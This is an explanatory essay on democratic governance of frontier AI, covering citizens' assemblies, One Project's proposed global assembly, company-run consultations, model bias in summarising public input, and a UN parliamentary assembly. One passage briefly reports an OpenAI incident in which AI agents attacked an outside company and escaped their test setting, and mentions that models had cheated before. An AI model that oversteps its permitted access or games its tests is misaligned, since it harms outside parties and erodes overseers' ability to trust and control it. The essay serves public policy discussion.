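According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had also suggested giving a worldwide citizens' assembly a place on OpenAI's board, either alongside the appointed directors or instead of them. The assembly would have had real power, but only over one company. In the stag hunt that would be of little use, because a board of cautious citizens would make OpenAI the only company pacing itself.

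In August 2026 Landemore wrote that, with a few years to spare, the right course would be in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and ideally to local referendums. "But we may not have that much time," she added, and she proposed a quicker three-tier consultation instead. A month later she and Tang were again proposing an assembly.

Her worry about time is reasonable. Six months passed between the lottery for the second climate assembly and its last session, even though its organisers had experience and money. At the growth rate in the UN Scientific Panel's report, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would become about twice as long during a six-month AI assembly. A local assembly can be faster. The 40 residents who took part in one in Snohomish County, in the American state of Washington, shared a language and a county government and did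 not have to consider China. They needed three weekends to agree on 35 recommendations about their county's use of AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

### One Project's assembly with binding powers

One Project is a non-profit co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein. Its paper *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) with the power to set binding rules. GAIA would have two main parts. Citizens' assemblies and other forms of public participation would set goals and red lines, such as which risks are unacceptable and what safeguards every developer must have. A technical body, answerable to the assemblies, would turn these into enforceable standards. Cities and states would hold their own assemblies on local matters, such as whether to allow a data centre.

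One Project also wants the public to decide what AI is for, receive a dividend from the wealth it creates, and own a governing share of every large AI company. GAIA would be the international institution for all of this, as well as for setting the pace. This creates a conflict of interest, because the same organisation would set the rules for the companies, hold shares in them and depend on their profits for the dividend. If a safety rule would halve the dividend, the members who had to approve it would be under some pressure to find the risk acceptable.

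Most of GAIA's force would come from existing governments and institutions, as One Project acknowledges. It lists several sources:

- controls on advanced chips
- laws such as the EU AI Act
- voting shares in AI companies
- taxes, and conditions on subsidies and bailouts
- lawsuits
- local agreements and bans

Each of these needs somebody with legal authority to act. A government would have to pass a law or sign a treaty that made the assembly's decisions binding, and a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. Getting the shares would be just as difficult. One Project thinks the most likely way to get them is a crisis in which AI companies need public money. The government that paid would then hold the shares, and would have to hand them to an international body voluntarily.

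One Project's examples do not show citizens' assemblies with binding powers either. It describes the recommendations of the French climate convention as binding, but they were not. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", then rejected some, and his government weakened others. In Ireland, voters made the final decision. One Project also cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping" to set AI rules. That is encouraging, but people who want a panel to help might still object to obeying one made up mostly of foreigners.

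One Project differs most from Landemore and Tang on China. Their proposal depends on Beijing trusting the arrangement, while One Project thinks GAIA could work without autocratic states if the democracies that control the chip supply chain act together. Withholding advanced chips would weaken China rather than reassure it, so it would gain less, in the game's terms, from racing on alone. This works only while the democracies hold the chips back, and the United States has already agreed to sell some powerful ones to China. One Project also compares China's position to the Soviet Union's at the IAEA, but the Soviet Union was a founding member.

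Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a smaller, American scheme with a more obvious source of power in federal purchasing. A randomly selected council of citizens would choose a few constitutions for AI models, and only companies that adopted one could get federal contracts. The US government could do this without a treaty. But the scheme would leave out everyone outside the United States, and companies that don't need government customers could refuse.

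### Which tasks suit an assembly

Both global proposals separate what citizens decide from what experts do, but "setting the pace" combines several tasks. The August 2026 blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* divides AI governance into four tasks and assesses how well each suits a citizens' assembly.

| Task | What it requires | Does it suit an assembly? |
|---|---|---|
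| **Setting values** | Time to discuss common aims and acceptable risk | Yes, very well |
| **Diagnosing an incident** | Speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information | No |
| **Emergency response** | Speed, within limits that the public has accepted | Only to set the limits beforehand |
| **Later review** | Judgement on whether institutions kept to accepted norms | Yes |

OpenAI's July incident shows how this could work. Months earlier, an assembly might have decided that a lab whose agents attack an outside company must tell the victim within a day and stop similar tests. When the attack happened, engineers and outside evaluators would have worked out what the agents did and how they got out. Officials would have enforced the halt without waiting for a meeting. Afterwards, the assembly would have asked whether OpenAI had behaved acceptably. It could have considered OpenAI's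 admission in its own report that models had cheated before, which Tang notes came out only after another company had suffered.

The table's division between values and diagnosis is sound, but the two overlap more than it shows. To decide how much risk to accept, members need an estimate of the risk, and specialists' estimates differ enormously. An assembly told that the chance of a catastrophe was 10% would probably choose a different limit than one told it was 0.1%. Members of the 2021 climate assembly tended to defer to experts, so whoever picked the experts for an AI assembly could have a large influence on the pace it set. Letting members hear from specialists who disagree, and question them live, would reduce this influence but not remove it.

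Reviewing decisions after they are made requires the labs' cooperation. An assembly cannot judge a decision if the company withholds the records, and the access promised to evaluators is of little help if their contracts forbid them to publish. A government could require disclosure by law. Otherwise, the assembly would mostly review incidents the press had already reported.

The four tasks suggest that the assembly should set the pace through conditions rather than dates or speeds. An assembly that voted in March for a six-month pause would be guessing what the models could do by September. If it voted instead that labs may continue only while their monitoring meets a certain standard, the decision would still make sense after the models had changed, and evaluators could check at any time whether labs met the standard. Labs would also know exactly what they were promising one another, which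 would make it easier to prove that one of them had broken its promise.

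## Worldwide public consultations on AI run by companies and coalitions

A global citizens' assembly takes months to organise and seats about a hundred people. AI companies could ask far more people much sooner. In August 2026, Landemore published a plan to use the companies' reach, a month before she and Tang proposed an assembly to pace frontier AI. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, and Landemore notes that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. She wants the companies to ask their users what AI should do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. The answers would form the basis of a global constitution for AI.

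### Landemore's three tiers

The plan starts with the fastest method and adds slower ones if there is time.

1. **A consultation through AI platforms.** AI models put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people and draft a short statement from the answers, which could be ready within months. Results by region would show where people disagree. For example, Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on individual privacy with the greater interest in development and control of data in Africa and India.
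2. **Live deliberation online.** People discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators. They can correct or replace the model's proposals, and they add human reasons for the ones they keep.
3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and regions hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, which the UN would convene, can then ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. This tier adds official standing and a wider range of people.

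Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since the people who answered might not be representative. More than two billion people are offline, and none of the three American companies offers its chatbot in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to join. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But American women waited more than 130 years for the constitutional amendment that guaranteed their right to vote, and Landemore wants to start with chatbots because there may be very little time.

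She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the Declaration, but she argues that governments and NGOs could cite the result as they do the Declaration, and that it might gain influence over decades. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. Those penalties would require the governments that control the research and the chips to cooperate. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration themselves in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, so campaigners could remind them of their own votes. A constitution based on chatbot users' answers would lack that endorsement unless governments gave it later.

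### Meta's Community Forums

Landemore sees Meta's first Community Forum as a preview of her second tier. The forums use deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefings, let them discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked on the forums with Meta. Participants met by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had not spoken. In 2025 the lab used the same method for a forum with several companies.

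| Forum | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta, December 2022** | 6,488 | 32 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| **Meta, October 2023** | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | How chatbots should behave |
| **Meta, October 2024** | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should treat users |
| **Six companies, November 2025** | 503 | India, United States | How companies should develop and deploy AI agents |

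The 2022 forum took place in 23 languages, with a control group that answered the surveys without deliberating. According to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, support for giving platforms access to video from members-only virtual spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Only 43% wanted platforms to remove spaces where bullying kept happening. Afterwards, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta's page about the forum, updated in March 2026, describes it as a pilot to establish "proof of concept" and lists no resulting policy changes (Meta). The company may have used the results internally, but participants cannot tell from that page.

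The 2023 forum covered 38 proposals on subjects such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine points in each country.

They call the participants highly representative, which is doubtful. Only a third of the people the polling company YouGov first interviewed expressed interest in taking part, and only 39% of those it then invited took part. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew Research Center found a few months later that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but that evidently did not correct for an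 interest in AI.

Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the forum complements advice from experts and others, and that Meta published the results so that others could use them too. The 2024 forum moved on to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants discussed how agents should provide proactive, personalised services, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

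Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 forum. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to those uses with safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* that the results underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. That may well be so, but a consultation tests a company much better when the public disagrees with it. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

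### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with public input

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid for experiments in consulting the public. In 2023 it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. One team worked on selecting a small set of statements that fairly represent a group's different opinions, instead of a single compromise. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

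In 2025 OpenAI returned to the idea. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for the models. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested and declined others. OpenAI made the final choice, but it at least told the public what had changed.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on a constitution based on public input. American participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, which put less emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

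Although the resulting model was less biased, Anthropic did not replace its standard model with it. In 2024 the company chose only one principle from the consultation, on respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution of its commercial models, which millions of people use. It did not repeat the consultation for its 2026 constitution.

### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with Claude. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, using 70 languages. Landemore mentions these interviews when arguing that her first tier can work.

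Anthropic's researchers set the goals and questions for such studies, and Claude drafts the interview guide (Anthropic). In each interview, Claude asked the set questions and improvised follow-ups. Other Claude-based programs then sorted the answers into categories. Claude also picked out quotations, which staff checked for identifying details before publication.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope was to do better and more meaningful work (19%). Many people who first talked about productivity turned out to want a better life outside work, such as more time with their families. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). Overall, 67% viewed AI positively.

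Anthropic points out that these were active users who already found AI valuable, and that Claude asked about their hopes before their fears. About 23,000 lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times North America's population. The main questions were about users' own hopes and experiences, so users had little reason to discuss what limits Anthropic should face. Even so, 15% raised concerns about governance, such as weak laws or too little democratic oversight.

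Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It planned a follow-up study on whether Claude improves people's wellbeing, and said it was designing more research on worries about the economy. It did not announce any change to Claude's constitution as a result of the interviews. The interviews show that a company can question people on this scale, but Landemore's first tier would also have to turn their answers into rules.

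### Global Dialogues and the coalition's poll

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs consultations called Global Dialogues, which are separate from the UN's Global Dialogue. Participants answer questions online and vote on one another's responses. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

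The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used these results to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate. But it doesn't identify particular decisions that the Dialogues changed. The organisation also turns public priorities into tests for AI models, which give developers more specific guidance than percentages do. Its funders include Google's philanthropic arm and its partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't completely independent of the companies, though it is more independent than Meta's forums are.

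The review also contradicts the other report. It counts six rounds and more than 10,000 participants, and says 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The other report gives 37% for that question and 58% for a different one about trust, so this looks like a mix-up.

In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about AI in democracy. They were cautious about the sort of process Landemore wants to start with. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 38% thought AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new rules on the common ground it found. Two thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if its decisions were more accurate than people's. The participants were mostly young, urban and at ease online, so unfamiliarity with technology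 does not explain their reluctance.

A larger consultation is still only a plan. The Stanford lab and Missions Publiques, which ran "We, the Internet", launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* describes the coalition's plan for 2025–26, which combines local dialogues with a global deliberative poll. The coalition aims to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, with each country's participants matching its population in age, gender and education.

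France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom support the coalition, which involves more than 80 civil society groups and companies, according to Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*. The coalition's first experiment was an assembly of about 70 students. It presented its work at an online workshop in March 2026 (Connected by Data), but by the start of December it did not appear to have held the global poll. If the poll goes ahead, it would be a useful comparison with Meta's forums because it would have government backers and no single company in charge.

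### How a model turns many answers into one text

A small team can read a few hundred answers, but not a hundred million. Governments already use AI to find patterns in large numbers of comments, a task called sense-making. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, lists sense-making among the most widespread uses of AI in public participation.

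A farmer might tell a chatbot, "My sons should ask their father, not the phone." The meaning of that remark could change at each of these stages before it reaches a global constitution.

1. **Interview.** The model asks a follow-up question. "Are you worried about wrong information?" invites a different answer from "Are you worried about losing respect?" The farmer may simply agree with whichever worry the model suggests.
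2. **Translation.** If the farmer used a word for a father's authority that has no close English equivalent, the English version may sound harsher or weaker.
3. **Labelling.** The model files the answer under a category such as "children's safety", "family" or "opposition to technology". If it can use only one, the others disappear from the count.
4. **Merging.** The model combines similar categories until the list is short enough. "Family" might end up under "human relationships", along with people who want AI to help them make friends.
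5. **Drafting.** The model writes a principle to cover the merged category, perhaps "AI should support healthy relationships and respect each person's choices." The second half is nearly the opposite of what the farmer meant.

Small labelling errors can greatly distort the measured support for rare opinions. For example, 20,000 people out of a million might want a ban on AI companions for children. A model that labels 90% of them correctly, but also applies the label to 1% of everybody else, would count 18,000 people correctly and 9,800 wrongly. Measured support would be 2.8% instead of 2%, and more than a third of the people counted would never have asked for a ban. Asking more people does not help, because the errors grow in proportion to the number of answers. The Collective Intelligence Project has found that AI models acting as judges are individually fragile and prone to bias.

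There is also evidence that AI can do this well. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) mentions Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which helps small groups find common ground. Members write their opinions, the model drafts statements and predicts which one the group will like best, and members criticise that statement before the model revises it. In British experiments, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Michiel Bakker, who helped lead that research, also suggested the global AI constitution that Landemore took up. The people whose opinions the Habermas Machine summarises can point out its mistakes, a safeguard that a single mass survey would lack.

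### The values that models bring to the draft

A model's leanings could affect every stage, particularly the drafting. In July 2026 *The Economist* measured these leanings by asking 25 frontier models questions from the World Values Survey. The survey has covered people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. Some of its questions place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing economic security and safety to emphasizing personal freedom.

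Most models' values were more secular and put more weight on personal freedom than those of even the countries with similar values, mainly Western democracies. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, notes that Grok, from Elon Musk's company, was an exception on religion. Landemore adds that some models went further in these directions than any human society, and that moral views varied less among the models than among people. Such a model might well recast a father's authority as "each person's choices".

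The language of the answers may matter too. The same article describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues asked models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the English answers. A consultation in the language of a country with little media freedom might therefore play down criticism of the government.

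Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. This would help where models differ, as they often do. For example, Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, while China's DeepSeek disagreed. But a debate would not expose a bias that all the models shared. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that American values persist in Chinese models, although an earlier comparison it cites found Chinese models more collectivist.

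*The Economist*'s results don't prove that a model would misreport other people's views. A model that gives secular answers might still summarise religious views accurately, as an atheist can. Researchers could test this by giving a model 10,000 answers they had already read, in which 30% of people wanted religious leaders to have a say over AI, and checking how its draft reported that view. The Collective Intelligence Project has a related test of how faithfully models represent the views of different social groups. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes continuous comparisons with the World Values Survey, which would show when a new version of a model had drifted further from the public's values.

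Bias during the interviews would be harder to correct, because it could change people's opinions before anyone recorded them. *The Economist* also cites an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, in which American Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican bias became more likely to take Republican positions, and Republicans shifted the other way after talking to a model with a Democratic bias. Asking everyone the same questions before any improvised ones would at least preserve their first answers.

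### Can a company set the question and ignore the answer?

The main objection to these consultations is that the company authorises the process, chooses the questions and decides what to do with the result. Better methods would not settle this objection, because participants still could not compel the company to act or correct it afterwards.

Companies have one advantage over the UN, which is that they can change their own models within weeks. DemocracyNext complained that no global authority had the power to act on a citizens' assembly's advice. Anthropic's principle on disability rights and OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec both reached people in many countries without a treaty.

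Outside experts can make sure that the briefings are balanced, as academics and civil society groups did for the 2025 forum, but this doesn't give them control of the agenda. Meta picked the four countries for its 2023 forum and, according to its *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), the subject of the 2022 forum. A balanced briefing on how human a chatbot should seem gives people no chance to say that Meta should release chatbots more slowly. None of the 12 topics in 2023 covered how fast to release chatbots or who should make the rules.

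Landemore's questions are much broader, and she wants the UN to guarantee that the process "does not end as one owned by" technology companies. But the UN would convene only the last stage, after the companies had asked the questions and their models had written a draft. It would be safer if the UN or the coalition wrote the questions at the start and appointed auditors to read a sample of the conversations. In September Landemore wanted the assembly on frontier AI to be independent of the labs, and the first tier needs some of that independence too.

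A company could also promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly within, say, three months and give reasons for those it rejected. This would create a docking point inside the company at very little cost. Had Meta done this, its 6,488 participants would have known what became of their advice. The company could still reject anything expensive, such as a rule that made chatbots less engaging for lonely people. None of these trials clearly shows a company accepting a recommendation that cost it a lot of money.

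Siu, who helps run the Stanford forums, wrote in September 2025 that voluntary experiments "aren't enough". Reuters had recently revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after the reporters asked about it. Meta had consulted people about chatbots and romance two years earlier, but the public still learned about the rules from journalists.

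Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that better procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having so much power in the first place. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises should make the important rules, with published reasons and an impartial way to challenge decisions. A law along these lines could require large developers to hold consultations, let a regulator add questions and oblige the companies to reply. It would apply only in the countries that passed it, though the companies might find it easier to consult everyone in the same way.

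In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans on a version of Landemore's question about who should govern AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. The most popular way to make sure AI benefits humanity, at 47%, was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety tests and a government power to block dangerous systems, but both would require legislation.

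## An elected world assembly and a constitutional convention for AI

People who answer a company's survey can't vote anyone out if the company ignores their answers. Some campaigners want to give the world's people elected representatives in a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations. Its members would at first come mostly from national parliaments, and voters would later elect them directly. A separate campaign has called for a convention, like the American constitutional convention of 1787, to write a founding charter for the global governance of AI, but neither body exists yet.

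### A parliament that would start as an adviser

The founders of the League of Nations considered adding a people's assembly, and in 1945 Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, suggested studying a directly elected world assembly. The current campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) began in 2007. By December 2025 more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had backed it, according to the Wikipedia article *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*. The European Parliament and the Pan-African Parliament have also endorsed the idea. Most of these supporters are parliamentarians, but governments would have to create the assembly.

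The UNPA Campaign's *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly* would let each state fill its seats from its national parliament or by direct election. The assembly would mainly give advice, and its powers could grow as its democratic legitimacy increased. Once all members were directly elected, the assembly and the General Assembly might, under certain conditions, jointly adopt rules that bind everyone.

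UNPA Campaign's *How could ordinary citizens play a part in the activities of a Parliamentary Assembly?* suggests that even an advisory assembly could summon UN officials to hearings and set up committees of inquiry. Members would sit by political group instead of by country, and opposition parties would have seats. An Indian opposition member could then publicly question the UN's technology envoy about AI, even if the Indian government preferred to avoid the subject.

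*On the First Branch of Global Governance* (2007) compares four ways to start a global parliament: amending the UN Charter, a General Assembly resolution, elections run by civil society groups, and a treaty among willing states. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a Charter amendment. Elections run by civil society groups would face the same trouble with voter lists and organised recruitment as ICANN's online election did.

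Creating a world assembly by a UN General Assembly resolution looks easier, but the General Assembly could hardly give the new body a power to command governments that it mostly lacks itself. Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies, and no country has a veto there. According to *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, a chapter of a book on UN reform, such a resolution would probably need a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if every member takes part, and a treaty among some 30 states might be quicker.

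### The European Parliament as a model

Supporters expect the assembly to gain power as the European Parliament did, which began in 1952 as a consultative assembly. In 1958 it had 142 members, all from the parliaments of six countries. Governments gave it more control over the budget in 1970, and voters first elected its members in 1979. Later treaties let it block the admission of new member states and the appointment of the European Commission, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 gave it an equal say with governments in about 45 more areas of law.

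The legal scholars Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, who have argued for a global parliament since the 1990s, think that representing citizens directly gave the European Parliament "an inexorable momentum toward empowerment" (The Nation's *Toward a Global Parliament*). Elections probably helped, but the Parliament gained budget powers in 1970, nine years before its first direct election. European governments were also already making common laws that bound their citizens, so they had law-making power to share with the Parliament, while the UN has much less.

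Other parliamentary assemblies have developed differently. The oldest, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, has met since 1949 and still cannot make laws. In June 2026 it adopted *Resolution 2662 (2026)*, which warns that efforts to make AI safe and bring it under democratic rules are falling behind the technology, but no government has to act on it. A UN assembly could easily spend its first 75 years without the power to make laws.

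### What an AI assembly would supervise

Democracy Without Borders, which runs the UNPA campaign, argues that AI crosses borders and therefore needs a UN regime. It proposes a framework convention on AI, followed by a more detailed protocol. An expert panel would advise the regime, and an AI Global Authority would carry out inspections, including of military AI. A parliamentary assembly would provide "oversight, scrutiny and democratic input", because a regime with that much power would need somebody other than governments and experts to watch over it.

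Since the UNPA does not exist, a dedicated AI Assembly would do this job at first, so AI governance would not have to wait for UN reform. A clause in the convention could transfer the work to the UNPA later, where members who handled both AI and other issues, such as climate, could notice when one policy undermined another.

The proposal doesn't specify who would choose the AI Assembly's members or whether the inspectors would have to obey it. If it had the powers that the campaign wants for the UNPA, it could respond when inspectors reported that a developer had refused them access to a data centre. A committee of the assembly might call the head of the authority to a public hearing, ask why the inspectors had waited three months to report the refusal, and then recommend a deadline. The committee could not force the developer to let the inspectors in, but its members could press for laws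 in their own countries that would.

National parliamentarians in the assembly could vote on laws and question ministers in their own countries, which members chosen by lottery could not do. Parliaments already cooperate on AI without a UN assembly. Members of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of parliaments, unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in October 2024 (IPU, 2026). The Kuala Lumpur Declaration of November 2025 contains 13 recommendations for carrying it out.

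Democracy Without Borders wanted a world conference on AI in 2023 to start negotiations. The UN has since created a scientific panel, but no convention or inspectorate exists, so an AI Assembly would have little to supervise. It could examine the UN's new bodies and the risk management framework that Guterres has asked governments to write.

### How many seats for India and Iceland?

India has about 1.45 billion people and Iceland about 390,000. If seats were strictly proportional to population, India would have roughly 3,700 times as many as Iceland. In an assembly of 800 members, India would have about 141 seats. Iceland would be entitled to 0.04 of a seat, so it would have no member unless it shared one with other small countries.

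Allocating seats by the square root of population reduces the gap. The square root of 1.45 billion is about 38,100 and that of 390,000 is about 620, so India would have 61 times Iceland's weight. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* uses a simple version of this rule, which takes the square root of each country's population in millions, rounds it to a whole number and guarantees every country at least one seat. On current figures, India would get 38 seats and Iceland one.

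The same chapter also discusses a formula based on the work of the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg. It averages a country's share of world population, its share of the UN budget and an equal share for each member state.

| Rule | India | Iceland | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One state, one vote** | 1 | 1 | Equality between people |
| **Strict proportionality, 800 seats** | 141 | 0 | Seats for small countries, and any real balance against India and China |
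| **Square root, about 800 seats** | 38 | 1 | Equality between people, though less than one vote per state does |
| **Schwartzberg's average, 567 seats** | 46 | 1 | Equality between people in rich and poor countries |

Under the square-root rule, one Icelander would still count as much as 98 Indians. The European Parliament also favours small countries, but much less. *Composition of the European Parliament* (Pukelsheim, 2024) lists six seats for Malta, which has about 521,000 people, and 96 for Germany, so a Maltese citizen has roughly ten times a German's weight. Schwartzberg's average would give the United States 48 seats, two more than India, although India has more than four times as many people. That might make the United States more willing to join, but Indians could fairly object that they were being given less weight for being poor.

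The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose gave the square-root rule a mathematical justification. In a close vote between two options, one person's chance of deciding the result falls with the square root of the number of voters. Someone in a country four times as large has half the chance of swinging the national result, so the country's vote should count twice as much to make up for it. This works if each country casts all its votes together, so the argument fits best where a government controls its whole delegation. The campaign wants to prevent such control, and UNPA members would vote individually.

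Governments could also combine rules for allocating seats. Ramirez (2024) calculates an allocation for the European Parliament in which 40% of the seats follow the square root of population. Portugal, with twice as many people as Ireland, gets about ten of those seats to Ireland's seven. In practice, European governments bargain over their seats, and governments would probably do the same for a world assembly.

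### A convention modelled on 1787

The Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi has proposed creating a global organisation for AI without first getting the major powers' permission. His model is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in June 1946. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the two countries never agreed.

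Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, says the plan would have amounted to "a federal and democratic world government". This overstates how democratic an authority run by 11 governments would have been. He blames the plan's failure on a process that needed the approval of all the veto-holding powers from the start, and he models his alternative on the making of the US Constitution. Five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention. The existing rules required all 13 states to approve any change, but the convention in Philadelphia decided that its new constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it.

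Guerreschi's version for AI would go roughly as follows.

1. As few as seven diverse states agree on a mandate and on rules for electing an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications.
2. Other states join. The United States and China can enter only together, so that neither side can take over the process.
3. The assembly writes a charter. States with more people and larger economies have more votes, at least until poorer countries catch up in literacy and internet access.
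4. The charter becomes binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it, a threshold given in Guerreschi and Savio's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...*.

Because all this would happen outside the Security Council, no permanent member could veto it. The resulting organisation would set safety standards, enforce bans on dangerous AI and run a shared public laboratory costing more than $15 billion, according to *Harnessing AI*. States that joined early would get temporary economic and political advantages.

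The first seven states would write the election rules, so citizens' role would depend on what those governments agreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the 1787 US convention a "platonic ideal" for this kind of process, but state legislatures chose its delegates, and most adults could not vote at the time.

In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*, Guerreschi (2023) planned for states to agree on the rules by the end of 2024 and for the assembly to meet in Geneva in 2025. The assembly does not appear to have met.

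### Countries without free elections

Jeffrey Laurenti, an American specialist on the UN, argued in 2003 that undemocratic states were an insurmountable obstacle to a world parliament. Members from these states would have the same title as elected members but take orders from their governments. Leaving these states out would exclude their citizens, who already have the least say.

Supporters reply that most members would still come from democracies. The UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) describes four ways of distributing between 675 and 809 seats, which would have given democracies between 56.9% and 67.1% of the members. These figures are 17 years old, and democracy has declined in many countries since. A narrow democratic majority would also have to vote together to win, and Americans and Europeans often disagree on AI.

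To protect members from their governments, UNPA Campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* also proposes secret ballots and a ban on recalling members mid-term. Governments could not appoint members directly, and delegations would have to include the parliamentary opposition. These rules could help in a country like Zimbabwe, where the government harasses opposition parties. But China's parliament has no opposition to include, and *A World Parliamentary Assembly* concedes that there may be "no easy solution" to a delegation of only Communist Party members.

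Secret ballots would prevent Beijing from seeing how a Chinese member voted, but they have a serious drawback. Canadians could not see how their own representative voted on AI, which they need to know to decide whether to re-elect them.

Guerreschi's answer in an earlier plan, *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?* (2007), was to admit any government that guaranteed free speech and a secret vote within the process itself. People could then speak freely about global questions even if they couldn't criticise their own government. That distinction seems unlikely to hold in a discussion of state surveillance. Strauss thinks that once enough countries had joined, even authoritarian governments would find it politically damaging to keep their citizens out. Those governments might well join for that reason and then send loyalists.

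People living under these governments seem keener on a world parliament than people in free countries. Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026) reports a September 2025 online survey of over 117,000 people in 101 countries. Weighted by population, 40% supported a citizen-elected world parliament for global issues, 27% opposed it and 33% were neutral. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, all of which are rated as free by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy. The United States had the third-lowest net support, at minus eight points.

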